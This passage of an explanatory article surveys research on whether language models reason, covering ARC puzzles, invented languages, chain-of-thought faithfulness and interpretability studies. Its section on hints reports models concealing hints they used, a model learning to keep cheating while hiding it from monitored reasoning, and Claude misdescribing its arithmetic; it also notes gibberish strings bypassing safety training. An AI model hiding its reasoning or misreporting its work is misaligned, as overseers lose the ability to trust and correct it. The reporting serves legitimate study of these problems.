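| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclear or no rule |
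|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct grids. o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27 per cent of its correct grids, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The human figure rises to 9 per cent if we leave out answers with no usable rule. The models gave the intended rule for most of their correct grids.

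The choice of rule matters even among rules that fit the demonstrations equally well. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was right about 96 per cent of the time, compared with only about 55 per cent when it stated an unintended rule that fitted. Just over half of its wrong grids came with such a rule. Neither o3 nor a user could have told from the demonstrations that the unintended rules were less likely to work.

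Not every unintended rule was a poor one. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a square touched an area of background that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the concept of containment, but a mathematician might well define "outside" in a similar way. Gemini's rule would also carry over to new shapes far better than a rule about the size of colour codes. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect, and they allow that unfamiliar ways of thinking can be an advantage in science. Mitchell similarly told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, is useful even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody fully understands.

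The researchers acknowledge that their comparison with people is flawed, because people saw coloured pictures while the models in the table saw digits. Nobody has tested whether people who saw only digits would also start sorting them. The rule a model stated matched its finished grid in more than 90 per cent of cases, but a model could produce a grid in some other way and then describe it accurately. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. A model may therefore use the intended concept on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

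The models scored far lower when they received pictures instead of digits. Gemini completed only 6 per cent of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. It often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so the gap probably came from misreading the pictures rather than from a poor grasp of the rule. The result still resembles potemkin understanding, because the model could state a rule without carrying it out. A gap between explaining and doing can have several causes, and the potemkin rates don't separate them.

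### The same rule, ten times over

One correct grid is weak evidence that a solver has found the rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. The researchers tested only models with public weights, which excludes the leading commercial ones. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten right in only 23 per cent.

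If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got all ten right in about 1 per cent of puzzles (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). So it does seem to have had a reliable rule for a fair number of them. For most of the rest, it either had only part of the rule or had the whole rule but applied it unreliably. It did best with the centre of a grid (83 per cent) and worst with counting (33 per cent) and telling same from different (36 per cent). Mondorf and colleagues checked the puzzles by hand but didn't report how people do on them.

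Their experiment with a much smaller network illustrates Chollet's point about practice. When they trained it from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of cases. With 24 examples of each, it solved them all in 58 per cent, well ahead of every language model in the study. By Chollet's definition, the network was no more intelligent the second time, because it had only had more practice.

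Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the numbers inside Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's three examples. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar numbers, even when their rules were otherwise different. The numbers grouped less strongly by the 16 concepts. The model may therefore have a general notion of "move this", but less of one for "inside". This is only a correlation, though, and the researchers haven't shown that the model uses the grouping to find its answer.

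In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combine the two lines of research. They treat the rule of each ARC puzzle as a small skill and test models on it in five ways, because a model that can complete the grid may fail at other tasks that depend on the same rule.

### Languages that nobody speaks

If models can only talk about concepts, they should fail when they have to act on a description of something new. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. The models received descriptions of the languages but no sample sentences, and the rules went against common patterns in ordinary text. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model without post-training, and a Qwen model both with and without a chain of thought. Each wrote 50 responses to every task.

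Their simplest task was to write a story. One prompt listed letter pairs that are very rare in English and asked for a story in a new language built from them. The other included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. If models merely repeat what they have just read, both prompts should produce stories full of the rare pairs. In GPT-4o's typical story, these made up 57 per cent of all letter pairs with the first prompt and 0.2 per cent with the second. OLMo and Qwen showed a similar contrast, but the Llama base model hardly used the rare pairs in either case.

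In a second group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". Words that appear close together in English usually have related meanings, so a model that followed this pattern would add a related verb. When the instructions stressed that the extra verb should be unrelated to the first, all the models produced less closely related pairs.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages, with 15 or more rules to follow at once. In the first language, "-qw" marks the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. Copying "-qw" from the first language to the second would turn the past into the future, so a model has to work out what the ending means and then find the ending with that meaning in the second language. All the models came closer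 to the right translation than random strings of letters would. This is weak evidence, because copying parts of the prompt could be enough to achieve it. Exact translations are much better evidence, and Qwen with a chain of thought occasionally produced them.

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text and found nothing resembling the tasks, apart from a few chance matches to one phrase. They conclude that the models can't be relying only on which words and symbols usually occur together, and their results support this for the better models. Applying a stated rule to symbols it has never been applied to before also comes close to meeting Shea's standard for reasoning.

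However, they refute only the popular version of the stochastic parrot argument, in which models do nothing but recombine familiar strings. Bender and Koller claimed that text alone can't connect words with the world, and an invented language made of letter pairs doesn't test that. Zimmerman and colleagues also say that they haven't demonstrated reasoning. The models had to follow rules they were given, whereas the ARC puzzles require the solver to find the rule. The task was also familiar, even though the languages were new, because training text includes many codes, grammars and translation exercises.

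The study is also designed to show that an ability exists, not to measure how dependable it is. In one translation task, the correct answer consisted mostly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with a chain of thought typically scored 0.65. GPT-4o, which had done fairly well on the other translation task, scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Without its chain of thought, Qwen did no better than GPT-4o, even with the same weights.

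## Are the written reasoning steps the reasoning?

Results like Qwen's better translations with a chain of thought make it natural to treat that text as the model's reasoning, but doing so combines three separate claims:

- Writing intermediate text improves the model's answers.
- The text improves them because of what it means.
- The text is faithful, so it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer.

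Hardly anyone doubts that writing out reasoning steps helps a model answer, but the meaning of the steps might play no part. The steps may help because producing more text gives the model more computation before it answers. The model may also have settled on its answer before writing the steps, like a pupil who guesses and then adds working to satisfy the teacher.

### Why more text allows more computing

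A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do in one pass, however long the problem is. Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 3. The ball moves to 5, stays there, moves to 4 and ends at 3. Each swap is easy to follow if you know where the ball was before it. But a transformer that has to answer at once has the same number of layers for a thousand swaps as for four.

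If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, all the layers are available for the next one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such text could add for an input of n tokens:

| Intermediate tokens | Number if n = 1,000 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve |
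| About log n | About 10 | Slightly more at most |
| About n | About 1,000 | Following any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Finding out whether one-way streets connect two places |

If a transformer can write a polynomial number of tokens before answering, meaning a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limits on transformers that answer at once depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. Some of the proofs also assume a slightly modified transformer, and all of them concern what a transformer could do with ideal weights. They explain how writing can help, but training may not produce a model that uses the text in this way.

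### Dots instead of words

If a chain of thought helps by giving the model extra computing, meaningless tokens might sometimes work as well as words. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots. They trained a very small model, with 34 million weights, to say whether a list contained three numbers whose digits in each column added up to a multiple of ten. In the list 24, 31, 55, 68, the first three numbers qualify because 2 + 3 + 5 and 4 + 1 + 5 both equal ten.

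When dots came before the answer, the model was right every time on lists of twelve three-digit numbers. Models that had to answer immediately were right 66 per cent of the time, close to guessing, even though they had trained for longer. The dots can help because the model can use each one to add a different pair of numbers, and a later layer can then check for a third number that completes the sum.

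This works because the model can process each pair without the result from another. Dots wouldn't give the model the extra steps it needs for the cups, because a result computed at one dot can reach a later dot only through a higher layer, and the model soon reaches its last layer. Writing "5" feeds the result back in at the bottom layer, which a dot can't do because it is the same wherever the ball is.

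To use the dots, the model also needed special training in which half of the examples spelled out the sums of the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than models without them. More natural step-by-step examples didn't teach it to use the dots either. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with dots than without them.

Some larger models now benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) added dots after systems of equations. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent, and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. On another task, which included questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", counting or reciting the alphabet helped DeepSeek about as much as dots did.

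The researchers could often find the intermediate results, such as Mozart's age, in the model's internal numbers at the dots. When they copied those numbers from one question into another, the first question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, and in 13 per cent of cases the model gave that answer. The model had therefore used the dots for calculations that nobody could have found by reading the text.

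However, the same research includes a case in which the written steps did reflect part of the model's calculation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solution to the equations, each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it down. The problems were simple, though, and the examples in the prompt set the format.

The mathematics also suggests that the text should matter when a problem needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can provide in one pass. Something in the text then has to carry results from one pass to the next, though perhaps in a form that people can't read. The text may be unnecessary if the model could have solved the problem in a single pass.

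### Solving mazes with the wrong notes

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the meaning of the reasoning text matters by training models on text unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 380 million weights from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A\* had explored it, and a correct route.

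A\* scores each square by adding the number of moves taken to reach it to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and it explores the lowest-scoring squares first. For example, a square three moves from the start and an estimated five from the goal scores 8. The algorithm's records have a strict format, so a program can check every line, which it couldn't do with pages of ordinary English.

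To train some models, the researchers swapped the search records between mazes but kept each maze's own correct route. On new mazes of the same type, a model trained on routes alone solved 10 per cent, one trained with correct records solved 80 per cent, and one trained with swapped records solved 83 per cent. On a second type of maze, which could contain loops, a model trained with correct records solved 56 per cent and one trained with swapped records solved 89 per cent.

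The models then received reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes. On the second type of maze, the accuracy of the model trained with correct records rose from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of its correct routes that came after a fully valid record fell from 81 to 43 per cent. This can happen when training checks only the route and not the written search.

The swapped records show that text can greatly improve a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the problem, but they don't show that models ignore relevant text. The model with swapped records may have done better because the other model relied on its records, so a mistake in one could lead to a wrong route. On the first type of maze, 98 per cent of the other model's correct routes came after a record with no errors. But in a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 52 per cent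 did, so the model often found a correct route despite a faulty record.

Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from further training Qwen3 8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text but is still much smaller than the leading models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by another group at Arizona State, also used small models trained from scratch, but on transforming strings of letters. The models' chains of thought worked on problems like those in training but failed when the transformation, length or format changed. Researchers can completely control the training data of small models, but these models may use text differently from large models trained on far more text.

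### Steps that make no difference

Researchers can also change a single step in a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model there and asked for its final answer. They then measured how much the change affected the probability of the model's original answer.

They tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second test matters because a step may seem useless only when earlier steps already contain the same information. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

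score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The effects are 0.01 and 0.30, so the score is their average, 0.155. The researchers called steps with almost no effect "decorative", and counted those that scored 0.005 or less.

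On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored that low, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These are recent models with public weights, some of them very large, but none is a leading commercial model.

A low score doesn't prove that a step is fake. If someone changes 7 × 8 = 56 to 7 × 8 = 57, a model may recognise the mistake and ignore it. Some low-scoring steps were checks of earlier work, which should change nothing if the work is right. But some checks didn't help even when the model needed them. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer.

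Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left most of Nemotron's accuracy intact, while removing the highest-scoring ones quickly reduced it. A small change to the numbers in those high-scoring steps also affected the answer, so their content must have mattered. Some of the written steps therefore contribute to the answer, but the whole text can't be taken as a record of the reasoning. High- and low-scoring steps are mixed together, so a reader can't easily tell them apart.

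### Hints that go unmentioned

Even if every step affects the answer, the text can mislead by leaving something out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the suggested answer, which meant the hint had probably influenced it, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the models admitted using the hint at rates that were often below 20 per cent in some settings but much higher in others.

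The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, are now several generations old, but the result wasn't limited to one kind of model. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues had found similar omissions in models that wrote out their steps only because the prompt asked them to. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues later found models justifying answers after the fact on ordinary comparison questions with no planted hint.

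Training may not correct this. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts whether reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when training strongly penalised text that revealed cheating, a model could learn to keep cheating while writing text that no longer revealed it.

Scott Emmons and colleagues reply that an incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for catching bad behaviour. Following a hint takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. They argue that on tasks a model can't do without a chain of thought, it struggles to hide what it is doing unless it has a lot of help. This fits the mathematics, because the model has to do part of the computation for such tasks in the text. But researchers would still have to check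 whether people can understand the part of the text that the model relies on.

### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati proposes that language models do approximate retrieval instead of reasoning step by step. A database returns a stored record exactly, while a language model, on his account, rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of the many texts it was trained on. This explains why it can produce new ideas and also why it makes things up.

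Kambhampati's main evidence at the time came from GPT-4, which solved about 30 per cent of a set of block-stacking problems. When his group gave the objects and actions unfamiliar names, GPT-4's performance collapsed, although ordinary planning programs had no trouble. Kambhampati also warned that people can supply the reasoning without noticing. If a user who knows the answer keeps asking the model to try again, the model only has to keep guessing until the user is satisfied.

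Reasoning models seem harder for this theory to explain, because they write out long solutions by themselves. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that they are still retrieving, by a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the intermediate text makes the right answer more likely to come next, much as people mumble related words to jog their memory. He also thinks that describing each step of a real solution before giving it would be harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

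Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, express part of this idea as an inequality. For a task T, there may be some additional text A such that

P(the model solves T when given T and A) > P(the model solves T when given T alone)

On this view, training teaches the model to produce a useful A for each task, and A doesn't have to make sense to people. For example, strings of gibberish can bypass models' safety training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text, and when the company retrained it to write more readably, its answers became less accurate. This view would also explain why models have improved so much in verifiable domains, where training can reward whatever text leads to correct answers.

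Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when intermediate text has a readable meaning, that meaning may be accidental. They therefore want researchers to stop calling the text "thinking" and users to check the solution itself. Their objection to the word continues an older complaint in AI about naming programs after mental acts. They make an exception for instructions that a model sends to other software, since the software has to be able to interpret them.

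The inequality doesn't favour retrieval over reasoning, because a useful intermediate result also makes a problem easier to solve. Evidence for retrieval has to show that the text helps for some reason other than its logical connection to the answer. The swapped maze records show this for small models, but the high-scoring steps in recent models suggest that content sometimes matters. Kambhampati himself calls approximate retrieval a working hypothesis.

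### Can an imitation of reasoning be reasoning?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the company's model had used a tool such as Lean for the Erdős proof, he answered that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason. He added that anyone could look at the chain of thought.

The text OpenAI released, however, was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw text from their reasoning models, so outsiders can't change individual steps in the text behind the proof to see which ones mattered. The proof is correct, but a readable summary is weak evidence of how the model found it.

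Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend the models without claiming that they think as people do. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model imitates the way people think aloud, uses what it has written to correct itself, and reaches conclusions it didn't start with, so they consider the imitation a form of reasoning. People also learn to reason partly by imitating others, and often use rules they don't fully understand.

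They compare this simulated reasoning to Kahneman's fast thinking, the quick judgements people make from experience. They concede that it is brittle, because the models lack common sense and direct experience of the world, and one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. But they think the phrase "stochastic parrot" no longer suits models that can learn from their own output.

Their argument depends on the model using the text it writes, but not on that text being faithful. They find little reason to believe that it describes a hidden process of logical reasoning inside the model. But if the text were as irrelevant as the swapped maze records, the model wouldn't be learning from it, and the imitation wouldn't be what solved the problem.

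Defining reasoning by behaviour also brings back the problem of Block's imaginary machine, which converses sensibly by looking up every reply. Kempt and Lavie could answer that the machine produces nothing new, because its programmers wrote all its replies in advance. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on how the machine works, so behaviour would no longer be enough to define reasoning.

### How to tell retrieval from reasoning

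Renaming the objects in a problem is a good way to test for simple memorisation, and newer models sometimes pass, as Gemini 3.0 Pro did on the disguised block-stacking task. But if approximate retrieval can also find problems with the same structure and entirely different wording, it starts to resemble following Polya's advice to look for a related problem. The retrieval theory could then explain both success and failure on renamed problems, so testing it would require some other prediction.

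One test is to change an intermediate result and see whether the answer changes as logic requires. In the cups example, the ball is under cup 5 after two swaps and ends under cup 3. Suppose a tester changes the model's note for the second swap to say that the ball is under cup 4. The next swap, of 5 and 4, would then move the ball to cup 5, and the last, of 4 and 3, would leave it there. A model that works from its notes should answer 5. If the notes only help it recall an answer, it has no particular reason to answer 5.

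An answer of 3 would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have used the written steps or might have corrected the mistake in them. Zhao and colleagues measured whether changing a step made the original answer less likely, which doesn't show whether the model moved to the answer implied by the altered step. The experiment that copied internal numbers between dots came closer to testing this, because it checked for a particular new answer. The model often moved towards that answer but seldom gave it.

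Even a model that always gave the right new answer might be retrieving memorised facts. The ball can be in five places and there are ten possible swaps, so 50 facts of the form "if the ball is under cup 5 and cups 4 and 5 change places, it moves to cup 4" cover every possible step. A model could memorise all 50, but it couldn't have memorised every complete game, because there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 swaps. To succeed reliably, it would have to retrieve the right fact at each step and use the result to choose the next one. People do long multiplication in much the same way, using times tables they learned by heart. Retrieving single steps is therefore compatible with reasoning, and the dispute is about whether anything general governs how the model combines them.

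### Do people explain themselves any better?

People are often wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. A model does much the same when it follows a hint and then justifies its answer without mentioning the hint. It can also incorrectly describe how it has just added two numbers.

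So it would be unfair to conclude from unfaithful explanations alone that models don't reason. But the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and looks like someone working through a problem on paper. Millière and Buckner point out that when someone writes out a proof, each written step is a key part of the input to the next. The swapped records and decorative steps show that this is not always true of reasoning models.

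People's written working isn't perfectly reliable either. It includes false starts and lines they never use, and a pupil may copy out a method just to please the teacher. But the teacher can check by setting a new problem that needs the same method, or by changing a number in the working and asking what follows. Researchers can run the same tests on a model, and the results are better evidence than how sensible the text sounds.

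## What do a model's internal computations show?

A chain of thought is text that the model has written, so even a sensible one may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Researchers can also examine the calculation itself by recording activations, the numbers that pass through the model's layers, or by changing some of them and letting the model continue. Working out what the activations mean is difficult, and is the task of mechanistic interpretability, a young field of AI research.

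### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small program that learns to read a fact from a model's activations. In the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, for example, the subject is plural. To find out whether a model registers this, researchers run the model on many sentences, record the activations in one layer, and train the probe to tell from them whether each subject is singular or plural. If the probe is also right about new sentences, the activations contain that information.

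A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Similarly, the speed of a laptop's fan shows how hard the processor is working, but turning up the fan by hand wouldn't change the result of a calculation. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, a probe given a record of the moves in a board game might work out the position without using the model.

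An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change the relevant activations, leave the rest alone as far as possible, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. In one experiment Millière and Buckner describe, erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at choosing verbs. They also propose a test for what caused an error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural". If changing the activations to "singular" also corrects the verb, the model probably made the error because it had represented the subject as plural.

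Interventions are therefore stronger evidence than probes, though they can mislead too. An intervention may accidentally disturb other information, or put the network in a state that no real text would produce.

### A board that nobody described

The best-known use of both methods is on a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move using only lists of moves such as "C5". They did not give it the rules or any description of the board.

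After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it wasn't reproducing memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings and retrained the network. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02 per cent.

A probe identified from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white with about 98 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only about 74 per cent accurate on an untrained network, so the higher accuracy did not come from the probe alone.

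Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until the probe read a different state for one square, as if the disc there had been flipped. Flipping a disc can change which moves are legal. Suppose a white disc lies between a black disc and an empty square. Black can play on the empty square because this would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap in that line, and the move might be illegal. Li and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The original predictions had an average of 2.68 errors against that board, and the average fell to 0.12 after the intervention.

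Editing the board encoded in the network's activations worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right moves for those positions from its training games, so its predictions must have depended on the encoded board.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe to read the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler one worked because the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe trained on that distinction, which only added up the activations with fixed weights, was right about more than 99 per cent of squares. To flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, the researchers only had to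 add one fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. A probe may therefore fail because researchers trained it to detect categories that the network doesn't use.

The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

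### How the network works out the board

These experiments show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but not how the model computes the board's state. The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found evidence that it uses many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

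The report's best guess is that the network has only such rules, though it doesn't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm. It found units that respond to the local patterns that make a move legal. Units in just three layers picked out about three-quarters of these 1,036 patterns almost perfectly.

Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When most squares are full, it may be able to find the legal moves with simpler checks. Yet flipping a disc in the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly at this stage, so it seems to use more than one method at once.

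An internal board and a patchwork of rules are compatible, because the network uses the rules to keep track of the board. Neither shows that the network looks ahead, and Millière and Buckner point out that there is no evidence of Othello-GPT playing out possible sequences of moves. There is evidence that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that also uses a transformer, looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that it represents the best future moves internally and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

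### From a shortcut to a general mechanism

A network can also learn a general method after starting with a shortcut. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer to follow chains of assignments in short programs. A simplified program might have these lines:

> b = 8
>
> c = 3
>
> q = b
>
> z = q

To find the value of z, the network has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8, ignoring c. The real programs had 17 lines, chains of up to four steps, and many irrelevant assignments.

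The network's accuracy rose in stages. At first it was about 12 per cent, because the network had learned only that the answer was a digit. It jumped to 56 per cent when the network began giving the number from the first or second line. This shortcut often worked because the long chains tended to start near the top. Accuracy finally rose above 99.9 per cent.

To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues ran the network on a program, then copied in activations from a run where the first number in the chain was different. Doing this at one place at a time let them follow the number along the chain to the answer. The network also stored numbers and variable names in separate parts of its activations. Swapping only the number part had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87 per cent.

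Millière and Buckner call the mechanism a clear case of non-content-specific computation, because it works the same way whichever letters and digits the program contains. One component handled both the second and third steps of a chain, so the network hadn't learned an entirely separate routine for each.

The network also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still sent that number straight to the end of the program, and it used the general mechanism only when the shortcut would have given a wrong answer. Finding a shortcut inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a general mechanism.

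### Steps inside a commercial model

Othello and seventeen-line programs are very different from ordinary language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in 2024. A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network that imitates the model using 30 million "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. They traced how these features affected one another, then tested their conclusions by intervening in Claude itself.

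In one test, Claude had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It correctly answered "Austin". The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to produce the answer, so Claude was not only recalling a memorised fact about Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Claude also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step method.

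Another test, on rhyme, indicates that a model can prepare for a later word even though it produces text one token at a time. Claude wrote a second line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ended it with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at that point changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

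The researchers also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Claude used many of the same features in all three languages. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" made it give a synonym in the right language, and replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot". The operation and the word it applied to were therefore separate enough to change independently. This is close to what Shea's standard requires, although the interventions sometimes had to be unnaturally strong.

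These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those results explained only a small part of what the model was doing. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. The method may have missed such features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan.

### Arithmetic with many small rules

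Most children learn a general method for addition, so addition is a good place to look for such a method in a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, the largest of which was Llama3-70B. They found instead that many of the units that mattered for arithmetic responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made certain answers slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, one unit favoured every answer between 150 and 180.

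An invented set of three rules shows how such units can find an exact answer:

- The answer is between 150 and 180.
- The answer is between 140 and 165.
- The answer ends in 8.

If each rule adds one point to every number that fits it, 168 and 162 get two points each, and only 158 gets three. No single rule calculates 226 − 68, but their combined points select the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a bag of heuristics.

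The researchers tested the idea by disabling units in Llama3-8B. About 1.5 per cent of the units in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91 per cent of these fitted a rule that the researchers could describe. Disabling all the units for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still made the right answer more likely.

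However, these models processed a number such as 226 as a single token, so they couldn't easily work through its digits as a child does. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a separate token for each digit might use a different method.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds 36 and 59 with a patchwork of methods, though a more orderly one. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. Another path uses only the last digits and a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

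When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Claude had learned from text to explain addition the way people do, but the researchers found no sign that it had carried anything. The explanation was unfaithful, although both the arithmetic it described and the answer were correct.

Claude also used the stored fact about 6 and 9 to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed Claude's prediction to 1998. In another problem, (4 + 5) × 3, Claude used the sum as an intermediate result on the way to 27. A memorised list of sums and answers wouldn't explain how Claude could use the same component in a bibliography.

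### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict extremely well without learning the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in systems it hadn't seen. They wanted to know whether it had made the same advance as Newton, who explained the orbits that Kepler had described. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

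F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

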